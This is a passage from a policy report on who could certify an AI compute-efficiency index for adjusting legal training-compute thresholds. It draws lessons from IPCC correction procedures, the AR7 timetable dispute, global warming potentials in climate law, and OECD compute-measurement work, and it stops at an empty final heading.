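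The protocol for errors, also from 2011, covers only mistakes of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Later research and disagreements over matters of judgement have to wait for the next report.

Someone who thinks they have found an error writes to the IPCC's secretariat, which passes the claim to the current heads of the relevant working group. If the heads think it deserves action and the chapter's authors agree that the text is wrong, the authors write a correction and the working group's Bureau approves it. If the authors disagree, the heads have two months to appoint a small review group, which has two months to reply. If that group finds an error and still can't agree with the authors, the IPCC's chair has another two months to appoint at least three independent experts, who have two more to propose what to do. If this also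 fails, the IPCC posts a "contested erratum", a signed statement that someone has raised the issue and that it will remain open until a later assessment. Corrections to a Summary for Policymakers also need approval from the Panel, which can delegate this to a small executive committee.

Resolving a fully disputed claim can take eight months, not counting the time for consultation and approval. That is quite reasonable for a statement about glaciers in a report that people will use for seven years. An index that tripled every year would double in that time, so its custodian might be correcting a value it had already replaced.

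The distinction between an error and new knowledge is still worth keeping. The wrong database entries in MIRI's early analysis were errors in the IPCC's sense, and a custodian should fix such errors at once. When refitting the Epoch Capabilities Index with better models changes old scores, nobody has made a mistake, so the change can wait for a scheduled update that developers know about in advance. The IPCC never had to decide how a correction affects duties that companies have already carried out, because its reports don't impose any.

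### The dispute over the seventh assessment

A full round of IPCC reports takes five to seven years. An efficiency index that starts at 1 and triples every year would reach 243 in five years and almost 2,200 in seven, so that schedule is too slow for updating a compute threshold. The seventh round, which began in July 2023, has also shown that a body working by consensus can fail to set a schedule at all.

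The disagreement is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement due to conclude at the UN climate summit in November 2028. Many governments in Europe, Latin America and small island states want all three volumes out before then. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, among others, want the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, recalled in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* that governments used to approve such timetables in minutes.

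At the March 2026 session, Saudi Arabia insisted on putting the timetable on the agenda. It warned that postponing the issue risked governments not approving the budget, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. In October, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, governments failed to agree on either the timetable or the budget. It was the sixth session in a row without a timetable, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the result as a serious funding crisis. By then delegates had four options, listed in Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026). The earliest would finish the third volume in September 2028 and the latest ten months later, in July 2029.

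An online session in December saved the 2027 budget but postponed talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Vautard called the announcement optimistic and even misleading because conditions would be very difficult.

Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, makes a reasonable case for the governments asking for more time. Authors are unpaid, and some scientists in poorer countries struggle to get leave from their regular jobs or to publish in time for inclusion, so they would contribute less to a rushed review. Zambia, however, thought the earlier dates were possible if the IPCC avoided overlapping review periods and gave developing countries more support, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate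 Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

Others suspect that major oil producers are simply stalling, and one account supports this suspicion. A French diplomatic source told reporters that opponents of the 2028 dates first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work, then dropped the proposal after China joined the majority, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. The IPCC's trust fund pays for experts from developing countries to take part, so cutting the budget would work against including them. But the source comes from one side of the dispute, and the countries that want more time don't all have the same motives.

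Whatever their motives, these governments could affect how the reports were used through the timing of their release, without challenging any scientific finding. An index is even more vulnerable to delays, because every missed update leaves the threshold too high.

### The United States leaves

The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, quit the organisation in January 2026, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, which in October still described the country as gone. American delegates had already stayed away from the Hangzhou session in February 2025, as Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reported, and the administration reportedly withdrew federal scientists from the discussions as well.

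The formal effect of quitting is less clear. The IPCC's procedures define its members as the countries that belong to the WMO or the UN, with no separate step for joining. By that definition, the United States would formally remain a member as long as it belonged to either, and press reports still count 195 member states, the same number as before it left. In practice, the IPCC has lost American delegates and money, and a later administration could presumably return by sending both.

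American scientists can still contribute, since observer organisations may nominate authors and the IPCC may invite individual experts. A custodian of an AI index could keep American expertise in the same way if the US government stayed out. The government's recognition of the result would be harder to replace, because so much of the world's computing power is in the United States. The EU could still apply the index to American models sold in Europe, but the index would lose comparability between countries where it matters most.

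### What a yearly index could borrow

The IPCC's Methodology Reports are probably the most useful precedent, though they get much less attention than its assessments. They contain guidelines for compiling national inventories of greenhouse gases. Governments agree on how to count emissions, and each country then counts its own without asking a plenary to approve the totals.

An index could divide the work in a similar way. Governments would negotiate the method, including the reference capability, the compute that counts and whose efficiency the index follows. A small technical staff would then apply the method and publish the values without a government vote. Delegates would therefore have to bargain before anyone knew which developers each future value would affect. Agreeing on a method can still be slow. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history*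 (2025) reports that the IPCC's methodology report on removing carbon dioxide from the air was a sticking point at one session, and that governments only reached a compromise on its content at the next, in October 2025.

The full procedure would be far too slow for the values themselves. Two rounds of review and a final round of government comments, at eight weeks each, take 24 weeks, not counting writing or the plenary. With threefold annual growth, that delay alone would leave the threshold 66% too high. With sixfold growth, the threshold would be more than double what it should be.

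The IPCC's Technical Papers are a better model. Experts and governments comment together for at least four weeks, governments comment again for at least four, and the authors finish the text in consultation with the Bureau. Unresolved government objections can go in a footnote. The parties to the UN's climate convention can request such a paper, much as governments that use an index might request a new value. Eight weeks of review would leave the threshold about 18% too high if growth is threefold a year, which is small beside the other errors in the estimate. A body certifying a yearly value would have to drop the rule that Technical Papers may only use material that IPCC reports have already assessed, because the value has to rest on new measurements.

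The rule on sources would also need some thought. The IPCC does not accept blogs or social media as evidence, and it treats reports from research institutions with extra care. Research on algorithmic progress moves quickly, and much of it, including MIRI's estimate, first appears online without peer review. A strict version of the rule would leave the custodian with little besides the older curve fits. It would make more sense to require the underlying data and code, so that the custodian's staff could rerun an analysis before relying on it. The custodian could adopt the IPCC's rules on disclosing interests almost unchanged. Disclosure may matter more here than in climate science, because many of the people who understand how frontier models are trained work for the companies that train them.

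Finally, a custodian should not need governments to agree anew to each product and each year's budget, as the IPCC does. Governments could fund it several years in advance and give it a standing instruction to publish on a fixed date, which they could suspend only by agreement. A few countries that disliked a value would then have to persuade the others to stop its publication, whereas at the IPCC they can stop publication by withholding consent.

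## How a number assessed by the IPCC became a constant in climate law

Climate law relies on global warming potentials (GWPs), which convert amounts of other greenhouse gases into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. Researchers calculate these values, the IPCC assesses them and publishes a table, and governments decide which edition applies. This process has been in use for about 30 years, which makes GWPs the closest working precedent for an efficiency index.

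### What the number measures

Tonne for tonne, methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide, but it lasts only about 12 years in the air on average, while some carbon dioxide stays for many centuries. To compare the two, scientists calculate what would happen if someone released a kilogram of each at once. They add up the extra energy each gas traps until a chosen year, the horizon H, and divide one sum by the other:

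GWP(H) = energy trapped by 1 kg of the gas over H years / energy trapped by 1 kg of carbon dioxide over H years

The IPCC's *Appendix 8.A* (2014), part of the fifth assessment report, lists the sums for methane and carbon dioxide. Over 100 years they are 2.61 × 10^-12 for methane and 9.17 × 10^-14 for carbon dioxide, so methane's GWP is 28. Over 20 years they are 2.09 × 10^-12 and 2.49 × 10^-14, so the GWP is 84. Methane reaches 80% of its 100-year sum in the first 20 years, while the sum for carbon dioxide keeps growing.

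Atmospheric science does not single out one time horizon as correct. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, offered 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion and attached no special significance to any of them, according to *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023), from the UN's climate convention, the UNFCCC. A few years later, negotiators chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions. A decent argument for 100 years came only after that choice, when economists worked out that it matches a discount rate of 3 to 5%, meaning that damage counts for that much less with each year of delay. A 20-year horizon implies a rate above 10%.

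Scientists also have to decide which effects to count. Methane slows its own removal from the air, adds to ozone and to water vapour high in the atmosphere, and eventually turns into carbon dioxide. The IPCC (2007) counted all of these effects except the last. In its fifth report it added a separate value of 30 for methane from fossil sources, because that methane brings new carbon into the air. Warming also weakens the uptake of carbon dioxide by land and sea, which causes more warming. The fifth report's main table included this feedback for carbon dioxide but not for other gases. Collins and Frame (2021) point out in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis* that including it for methane as well gives a value of 34.

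### Methane's value from report to report

| IPCC report | Methane over 100 years | Methane over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1996) | 21 | 56 |
| Third (2001) | 23 | 62 |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | 72 |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 (fossil 30) | 84 (fossil 85) |
| Sixth (2021) | 27.0 (fossil 29.8) | 79.7 (fossil 82.5) |

The 100-year values of 21 and 25 both appear in a corrected table from the IPCC (2012). The sixth report's values are in its chapter on the Earth's energy budget. The third report's values and the second's 20-year value come from a compilation in *Rethinking methane from animal agriculture*.

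Multiplying a country's methane emissions by a value in the table converts them to carbon dioxide equivalent. A country that emits one million tonnes of methane a year therefore emits 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the second report's 100-year value and 28 million under the fifth's. The total rises by a third, although the country emits the same amount of methane.

The value barely changed between the fifth and sixth reports, but this was partly luck. Collins and Frame, both lead authors of the sixth report's chapter, list the revisions in order, starting from 28.5. Updating the concentrations of gases in the air raised the value to 29.5, and recalculating how strongly the gases trap heat raised it to 35.2. Allowing for fast adjustments in the atmosphere lowered it to 30.4, new findings on chemistry lowered it to 27.7, and a revised lifetime lowered it to 26.4. Including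 the carbon feedback by default then raised it to 27.9, which is between the published values for fossil and non-fossil methane.

The fifth report's value of 28 for methane and the sixth report's 27.9 therefore follow different conventions. With the feedback included in both, the value fell from 34 to 27.9, or 18%. A custodian of an efficiency index could easily hide a real change in the same way if it revised the method and the data at once. To avoid this, it would need to recalculate the old values with the new method and publish both series.

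All these values are also very uncertain. The sixth report gives a margin of ±11 for methane over 100 years, so its non-fossil value could be anywhere from 16 to 38, a range that includes every 100-year value in the table. Governments still multiply by 28 and leave the range out of the calculation. This is encouraging for a custodian who wants to certify a central value with a margin of error, because a government can adopt the central value without anyone pretending it is exact.

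### How the treaties choose a value

The IPCC recommends no particular metric, because the best choice depends on the purpose. The countries that have joined the climate treaties choose the metric. The Kyoto Protocol requires its GWPs to be accepted by the IPCC and agreed by the treaty's governing conference. These two steps correspond to certifying and adopting an efficiency index.

UNFCCC's *Common metrics* lists the decisions. The delays below are in calendar years, counted from the report's publication to the decision:

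| Report | Decision to use its values | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1996) | 1996, for industrialised countries' reporting | Under 1 year |
| | 1997, for the Kyoto Protocol | 1 year |
| Third (2001) | None | |
| Fourth (2007) | 2011, for the second Kyoto period | 4 years |
| | 2013, for industrialised countries' inventories from 2015 | 6 years |
| Fifth (2013) | December 2018, for the Paris Agreement | 5 years |
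| | November 2022, for all reporting under the convention by the end of 2024 | 9 years |
| Sixth (2021) | None yet; governments agreed to consider an update by 2028 | |

Putting a decision into practice took even longer. Industrialised countries began using the fourth report's values in their inventories eight years after it was published, and the deadline for every country to use the fifth report's values came 11 years after that report was published.

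Governments made the early decisions quickly, and the long delays began once binding limits depended on the values. Suppose a country emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and one million tonnes of methane, and has promised to stay within 71 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. If each tonne of methane counts as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the country exactly meets its limit, but if the value is raised to 25, the same emissions exceed the limit by four million tonnes. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* compares such a revision to moving the goal after a player has kicked the ball, and gives this as the reason the Kyoto Protocol kept the 1996 values. Governments reaffirmed those values in 2002, a year after the third report, and switched to the fourth report's values only for the second Kyoto period, when countries took on new limits.

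Under the Paris Agreement's rules, countries use the fifth report's 100-year values, or those of a later report if governments agree to adopt them. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute takes this to mean that governments will update the values as the IPCC releases new ones. In November 2022, 15 months after the sixth report came out, governments chose the fifth report's values again. They wanted the convention and the Paris Agreement to have the same reporting rules, and evidently cared more about that than about using the latest values.

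Naming a table was also too imprecise, because the fifth report's table has two values for methane. Governments did not specify until 2021 that countries should not use the one for fossil methane. Collins and Frame explain when each value is appropriate. Suppose an oil field's fuel contains 1,000 tonnes of carbon, of which 20 tonnes escape as methane. If the inventory already counts all 1,000 tonnes as carbon dioxide, the lower value gives the right total, and the fossil value would count some of the carbon twice.

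The sixth report could cause more confusion of this kind. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* found the report's methane values spread over three sections and two working groups' volumes. Governments avoided this problem in their decision on industrialised countries' inventories by copying the values into their own annex (UNFCCC, 2013). An index would similarly need a single official page with one legally relevant value for each date.

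### How countries count their own emissions

Using methane's GWP requires a count of methane emissions. The IPCC's Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories writes the method for counting them. The IPCC set up the task force in 1998 to take over work that the panel had begun with the OECD and the International Energy Agency. The task force prepares the Methodology Reports described earlier, including a 2019 report mentioned in Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*.

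The basic method is to multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor. If a country has 10 million cattle and each produces 100 kg of methane a year, the herd emits one million tonnes. The guidelines provide default factors for countries with little data. Countries with better data can use factors measured domestically, and those with the best data can use detailed models or direct measurements. The task force also keeps a public database of emission factors.

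National emission factors can differ because cattle and their feed differ, but every country should use the same GWP, because a tonne of methane warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. AI regulators also need a shared conversion factor and a shared way of counting. The efficiency index would be the conversion factor, and the guidelines would tell developers how to count training compute, including hard cases such as abandoned runs and text generated by other models. As in climate reporting, the method could depend on the data available. A small developer could estimate its compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, while a large one would have to use its data centre records.

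### Where different values survived

Laws that drew on the same IPCC table could still use different numbers. New York State's climate law of 2019 specified a 20-year horizon, and the state's regulators took the fifth report's value of 84 for methane. One million tonnes of methane therefore counted as 84 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the state's accounts and 28 million under the Paris Agreement's rules. New York had a reason to use the 20-year horizon, which makes stopping a gas leak worth three times as much relative to cutting carbon dioxide. But its totals could not be compared with other governments' without recalculating them from the figures for each gas.

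Other laws kept old values. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to phase down the refrigerants known as hydrofluorocarbons, uses the fourth report's GWPs. So do the EU's 2024 regulation on these gases and the American law of 2020 that limits them. The common refrigerant HFC-134a has a value of 1,430 in the fourth report, 1,300 in the fifth and 1,526 in the sixth. A tonne of it can therefore count as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide against a European company's quota and 1,300 in the national inventory. As with the Kyoto limits, changing the value would change the size of quotas that governments have already negotiated.

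The most serious disagreement is over GWP*, a newer method designed to track temperature more closely. If a country's methane emissions stay constant, new methane roughly replaces what decays, so the warming they cause stays nearly level. Constant carbon dioxide emissions keep raising the temperature because the gas accumulates. The usual 100-year GWP does not reflect this difference. According to the IPCC, it overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of 3 to 4, and understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of 4 to 5 over its first 20 years.

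GWP* therefore counts mainly the change in emissions over the past 20 years. If E is a country's methane emissions, their equivalent in carbon dioxide is:

GWP × [0.28 × E(now) + 4.24 × (E(now) − E(20 years ago))]

Using the value of 28, the standard method gives 28 million tonnes for any country that emits one million tonnes of methane today. Under the alternative method, the figure also depends on the country's past emissions. It is about 8 million tonnes if the country has emitted the same amount for 20 years, and 127 million if it emitted none 20 years ago. If it emitted 1.1 million tonnes 20 years ago, the figure is minus 4 million, as if the country were removing carbon dioxide from the air.

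Both methods can be right because they compare a country's emissions with different things. The UNFCCC workshop report explains that the standard GWP measures an emission's warming relative to no emission, while GWP* measures it relative to the warming that past emissions have already caused. GWP* is better for predicting temperature but much worse for dividing the effort among countries, because it rewards a country with large, long-established herds for a small reduction and penalises a poorer country for building up herds. IPCC authors acknowledged these distributional effects, but those who assessed the physical science left questions of fairness to others.

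Governments kept the 100-year GWP as the official metric and let countries report other metrics as a supplement if they state the values and their source. This kept national totals comparable, though it did not settle the argument. A custodian could do the same with algorithmic progress by publishing frontier estimates alongside a catch-up index, with only the index having legal force.

The first convention could become permanent. The IPCC working group on cutting emissions used the 100-year GWP partly because the Paris rules and most of the research already used it. The group also found it hard to change metrics because many studies report only the combined total, not the individual gases. A custodian could reduce this risk by publishing the benchmark scores and compute figures behind every value, so that others could recalculate the index differently.

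### What carries over to an efficiency index

A scientific body can supply a number without deciding how governments should use it, as the IPCC did with GWPs. Governments with opposed interests will adopt such a number even when it might be wrong by 40%. Saudi Arabia and the small island states cannot agree on when the next IPCC reports should appear, but the same emissions reporting rules apply to both. They only had to agree that everyone would use a 100-year horizon, whether or not they thought it was the correct one.

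The largest difference is that an AI efficiency index would change much faster than methane's official value, which took 17 years to rise by a third, from the second report to the fifth. An index that triples every year rises by a third in about three months. If governments took four years to adopt each value, as they did for the second Kyoto period, they would leave the threshold 81 times too high. Adopting values one at a time would therefore not work. A law would have to adopt the method once and then apply each new value automatically, perhaps after a few weeks in which governments could object.

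Governments have not accepted automatic updates even for methane, whose value changed by only 12% between the IPCC's fourth and fifth reports. This is a bad sign for automatic updates to an AI index, but a weaker one than it seems. Governments had a good reason to freeze the values used in emission limits, because a new value changes what a country has promised. But a compute threshold meant to mark a fixed capability stops marking it if the index is frozen.

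A methane molecule has the same properties today as in 1990, so the IPCC's revisions to its global warming potential (GWP) mostly reflect better knowledge, along with slow changes in the atmosphere. An old GWP therefore remains a fair estimate of almost the same quantity, but an old value of an efficiency index goes out of date because the quantity itself keeps changing.

Finally, any well-equipped laboratory can measure how methane absorbs radiation, and regulation doesn't change the result, whereas developers can respond to regulation, for example by keeping an unusually efficient model's compute figure secret so that the index comes out too low. National inventories are a closer parallel than GWPs, because governments report on themselves and have an interest in the result. Under the climate treaties, governments must report, and expert reviewers check their figures. Whoever compiles an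 efficiency index would need similar access to developers' records, and governments would have to require it by law.

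## What the OECD measures, and whether it could keep the index

The OECD has some experience with the shared methods that national reporting needs, because it helped the IPCC begin its work on emissions inventories. Since 2021 it has also been trying to find out how much AI computing capacity each country has. That work locates hardware, whereas the efficiency index would measure how much capability a unit of training compute produces.

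If a country doubles its stock of AI chips while training methods stay the same, the efficiency index does not change. If researchers then learn to train the same model with half the compute, the index rises to 2, even with no new chips. The OECD's hardware figures would therefore be of little direct use to a custodian of the index. The OECD's procedures and its skill in making statistics comparable matter more.

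### The 2023 blueprint

Many governments wrote national AI strategies without checking whether they had enough computing to carry them out. In 2021 an OECD expert group began developing a way for countries to work out how much AI compute they have, how much they need and how they compare with others. The resulting OECD report, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), found that no country had either sufficient data on its own capacity or a targeted plan for it.

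The blueprint defines AI compute as layers of hardware and software, including chips, memory, storage and networks, that run specialised AI work efficiently. AI compute is therefore equipment, whereas training compute is a number of operations. The expert group could not find one unit that covered all the equipment. In one place the OECD also confuses the two ideas by giving the growth in compute needed to train models in operations per second rather than total operations. This error does little harm in a planning guide but would be unacceptable in the manual for an index.

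Countries had so little data for several reasons. Companies treat their figures as trade secrets, and the same data centre may switch between AI and scientific modelling. A business can also rent machines located in a second country and owned by a company from a third, so governments have to decide which machines count as domestic. In the expert group's survey, which drew 118 complete responses, only 27% of respondents measured their AI compute capacity regularly.

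The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In November 2022, China had 32% of the world's top 500 supercomputers and the United States had 25%. But the United States had 44% of their combined performance, and China had 11%.

The OECD mentions algorithmic progress only in passing. It notes that the compute needed for training has grown by a factor of hundreds of thousands since 2012, even though better algorithms reduce that need. It does not estimate the size of the reduction.

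### Counting cloud regions

In *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues turned part of the blueprint into a working method. They count cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres in one area where a company rents out computing to the public. They leave out government supercomputers and companies' private clusters, whose owners publish much less about them. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, the method covers nine providers that receive over 70% of world spending on public cloud services. Researchers check the providers' websites and customer interfaces to see which AI chips each region offers, then count the regions in each country.

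The details come from an October 2023 pilot described in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024). The pilot covered Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The researchers sorted regions mainly by which of three generations of Nvidia chips were available there: the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023). They treated the two newer chips as suitable for training advanced models and the V100 as more useful for running finished ones. They also looked for two versions that Nvidia had made for China to get round American export controls, but no provider offered them.

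| Cloud regions offering | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the chips | 27 | 22 | 101 |
| H100 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| A100 | 9 | 18 | 48 |
| V100 | 19 | 17 | 81 |

The pilot found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, including regions without AI chips. Thirteen OECD members had chips suitable for training, and four more had only older ones. The other members had none in the public cloud.

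The count's main weakness is that it ignores how many chips each region has, so a region with a few dozen A100s counts as much as one with 50,000. The researchers interviewed ten experts, including three from cloud providers, and none was willing or able to supply a figure. The experts generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type, which would explain why China can lead in the table although the United States has most of the computing power in the largest known clusters. The pilot also left out chips that cloud companies design themselves, such as Google's.

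A later count by the Oxford researchers found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could host training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Some of the increase is presumably real, but the later count also covered more providers, so the two totals do not show how fast capacity grew.

The OECD has since automated the method. Its current data page covers seven providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. It plans to add others, including Huawei and Oracle. A program regularly asks each provider's public interface what is on offer in each availability zone, a smaller unit than a region, and the OECD sorts the chips into four tiers:

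| Tier | Train models | Fine-tune models | Run models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | H100 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | V100 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | T4 |
| 4 | No | No | No | P100 |

The OECD gives each zone the tier of its best chip and publishes, among other indicators, the share of a country's zones in each tier. A country with two zones, both in Tier 1, therefore scores 100% for that tier, while a country with ten of its 40 zones in Tier 1 scores 25%. The data still don't include the number of chips, though the OECD hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity.

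Updating such a series takes little work once a program does the counting, which would help a custodian. However, the series has changed its unit and its list of providers, and the OECD advises caution when comparing versions. A government can tolerate these changes in a map of cloud services, but not in an index that moves a legal threshold. The page also lists one Google chip, the TPU v3, in both Tier 1 and Tier 2. If a legal duty depended on the tier, a developer and a regulator could each cite the entry that suited them, much as the IPCC's two values for methane left room for confusion.

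### The OECD's work on capability and progress

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, introduced in a trial version (OECD, 2025), come closer to what an efficiency index needs. More than 50 experts spent five years developing them. They compare AI with humans on nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects, and rate it on a five-level scale for each. A 245-page technical report (OECD, 2025) explains the method and responds to criticism from an initial peer review.

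A scale with so few levels could still work for an index, because the index only has to track one fixed level of capability. But the custodian would need a way to test whether any given model has reached that level, including a small model from an obscure developer. The OECD's indicators rate what leading systems can do, based on experts' reading of the evidence. They don't score every model, so they can't be used to identify the one that reached the level with the least compute.

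The OECD has also published scenarios of AI progress to 2030, ranging from a stall to rapid acceleration, which the 2026 Safety Report used in its discussion of the coming years. Lawmakers could use these scenarios to test an indexing rule before adopting it, although scenarios cannot supply the index value itself. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 2 × 10^24 after four years. At tenfold a year it would fall to 10^21, and a law written in expectation of the slower rate would cover a huge number of developers.

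The OECD released the OECD.AI Index in February 2026 to measure national AI capabilities and governments' progress in carrying out its recommendation on AI (OECD, 2026). The index combines 28 indicators of countries' policies and AI sectors, grouped under five policy areas (OECD, 2026, technical paper). A country can, for example, improve its score by changing its policies, without any change in how efficiently developers train models.

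The OECD's economists have a technique that more closely resembles an efficiency index. National accounts do not show AI spending separately, so the OECD's *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (2025) starts from broader categories, such as research or software, and multiplies them by the estimated share that belongs to AI. The shares come from patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics. If a country spends €10 billion on research and the share is 4%, the estimate is €400 million. Raising the share to 6% would raise the estimate to €600 million, even if actual spending had not changed. An efficiency index changes a threshold in the same way, and OECD statisticians are used to defending such factors.

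Much of the OECD's other AI data comes from private companies. The OECD names Hugging Face, AIKoD and Artificial Analysis as its sources for AI models. Artificial Analysis also produces the composite score that MIRI used for its estimate of algorithmic progress. An OECD index built on that score would change whenever the company changed its tests, unless the OECD obtained the right to keep an old version running.

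None of this work includes an efficiency index, and the OECD has announced no plan for one.

### How an OECD text gains authority

Governments stand behind some OECD documents much more firmly than others:

| Form | Who endorses it | Effect on governments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper | Its authors | None | The cloud-region method |
| Secretariat report | The Secretary-General | None | The OECD.AI Index |
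| Committee paper | A committee of member governments | None, but they have approved its publication | The 2023 blueprint |
| Council recommendation | The member governments together | A political commitment | The 2019 recommendation on AI |
| Council decision | The member governments together | Legally binding | The 1981 decision on chemical test data |

The blueprint is an example from the middle of this table. OECD staff drafted it with an expert group that met every three to four weeks and had co-chairs from Nvidia, Anthropic and the British government. Lennart Heim, who later co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds*, helped draft it. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where member governments are represented, approved it in December 2022, about 20 months after the group first met.

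A committee, and perhaps then the Council, could approve the method for an index, while the staff published each value under the Secretary-General's authority. Even committee approval doesn't have to be slow. In November 2025, one OECD committee approved a paper by written procedure, which does not require a meeting. But the OECD can take a long time to settle on a method. The cloud-region pilot used data from October 2023, and the OECD's working paper on the method appeared two years later.

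The OECD also has a quality framework for its statistics, which covers relevance, accuracy, credibility, timeliness, accessibility, ease of interpretation and coherence with other figures. For an AI index, accuracy and timeliness would often conflict, because waiting for more test results makes an estimate more accurate but less current. In 2015 the OECD Council recommended good practices for national statistical systems, including professional independence.

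If the OECD both compiled and certified an efficiency index, it would be judging its own work, so these rules don't amount to outside certification. The OECD could reduce the problem by letting an outside body review the method.

The OECD would also need to consider who funds and advises the index. A private foundation gave a grant for the OECD.AI Index, and the OECD (2025) acknowledges European Union funding for its technical report on the Capability Indicators. Such funding is ordinary for research, but it would look worse if the EU paid for an index that its own law used, or if an employee of a company just above the threshold led the group that chose the method.

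### The definition that governments copied

The best evidence that governments will use an OECD text on AI is its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version, which the blueprint quotes, covers machines that pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. In November 2023, members dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives, added content to the list of outputs, and described a system as inferring from its input how to produce those outputs.

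The EU was finishing its AI Act at the time, and the Act's definition follows the OECD's revised text almost word for word. California's frontier AI statute describes an AI model in very similar terms. The OECD cannot impose laws on the EU or California, but its text ended up in both of the laws whose compute thresholds are discussed here.

This precedent is encouraging but limited. Both laws define AI in similar words, but one sets its compute threshold ten times higher than the other, so lawmakers agreed on the concept without agreeing on a number. The European Commission still had to publish guidelines in 2025 on what the definition covers. Lawmakers also copied the wording into their own statutes, so another revision by the OECD would change neither law. That is tolerable for a definition that might last five years, but an index would need laws that refer to the OECD's current value,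 and a legislature may be much less willing to pass one.

The definition's later history suggests how the OECD could be given the task. After members revised the whole recommendation in May 2024, ministers told the Digital Policy Committee to keep developing practical guidance on carrying it out, according to the OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI. Ministers could issue a similar instruction for an efficiency index. The existing instruction might cover a study of methods, but reading it as a mandate to certify numbers that trigger legal duties would be a stretch.

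### Manuals, school tests and chemical data

The OECD's longest experience is in getting countries to count things the same way. Its Frascati Manual, first published in 1963, defines research and development for statisticians, and many non-member countries use it too. A similar manual for training compute would be useful even if governments never adopted an index, because the EU and California already make developers count the operations used to train their models.

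PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, is a close technical match for an efficiency index, which would need every feature described here. Its reading scale began in 2000 with an average of 500 across OECD countries. Each round adds new questions and repeats some old ones to link the scores over time. The contractors who analyse the results use the same type of S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index to relate a pupil's ability to a question's difficulty. They also estimate how much error the linking adds.

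PISA is slow, though. The OECD published the results of its 2022 tests in December 2023. A custodian could test models much faster than the OECD tests pupils, because it wouldn't need a sample of schools.

The OECD's work on chemicals deals with a different problem, which is how one government can trust a measurement made in another country. Under the 1981 decision, members must accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories followed OECD test guidelines and good laboratory practice. National authorities inspect the laboratories. A manufacturer therefore does not have to repeat the same test in every market, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical.

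This arrangement would suit training compute well. A government would check the records of developers on its territory against an OECD manual, and other governments would accept the result. The OECD would combine the checked figures with test scores to produce the index. It would not need its own inspectors, and each government would still decide what duties to attach to a model.

### What the OECD lacks

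The OECD has no power to inspect developers' training records, so it would depend on national law for access, and current law provides too little. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission only about models that reach the compute threshold, but an efficiency index depends on models below it, because those models match older capabilities with less compute. The Commission can ask many developers of smaller general-purpose models for their compute figures, but the Act exempts many of the openly available ones, and confidentiality rules might stop the Commission from sharing what it learns.

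The OECD's dependence on member governments is another weakness. Its Council normally acts by agreement of all members, though a member may abstain and let the others proceed. Governments also fund the organisation and set its programme. The largest contributor is the United States, where several of the companies most affected by a compute threshold are based. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the global tax deal negotiated at the OECD had no force in the United States. The United States could reject an efficiency index in the same way, and the OECD could do little about it.

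The United States is an OECD member, but China, home to many of the leading AI developers outside the United States, is not. Chinese models are especially important for an efficiency index because developers short of advanced chips have a strong reason to save compute. The OECD could test openly available Chinese models and estimate their compute from published details, but it could not inspect the developers' records. The Chinese government would also have little reason to recognise a value produced by an organisation in which it has no vote.

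These limits matter less if the aim is a common index for the EU, the United States and other willing governments. The OECD is the strongest practical candidate among existing organisations to keep such an index, because it employs statisticians and already publishes regular series. Even with better statistics, though, its membership would be a serious handicap in issuing a certificate that every country would recognise.

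### Ways to include more countries

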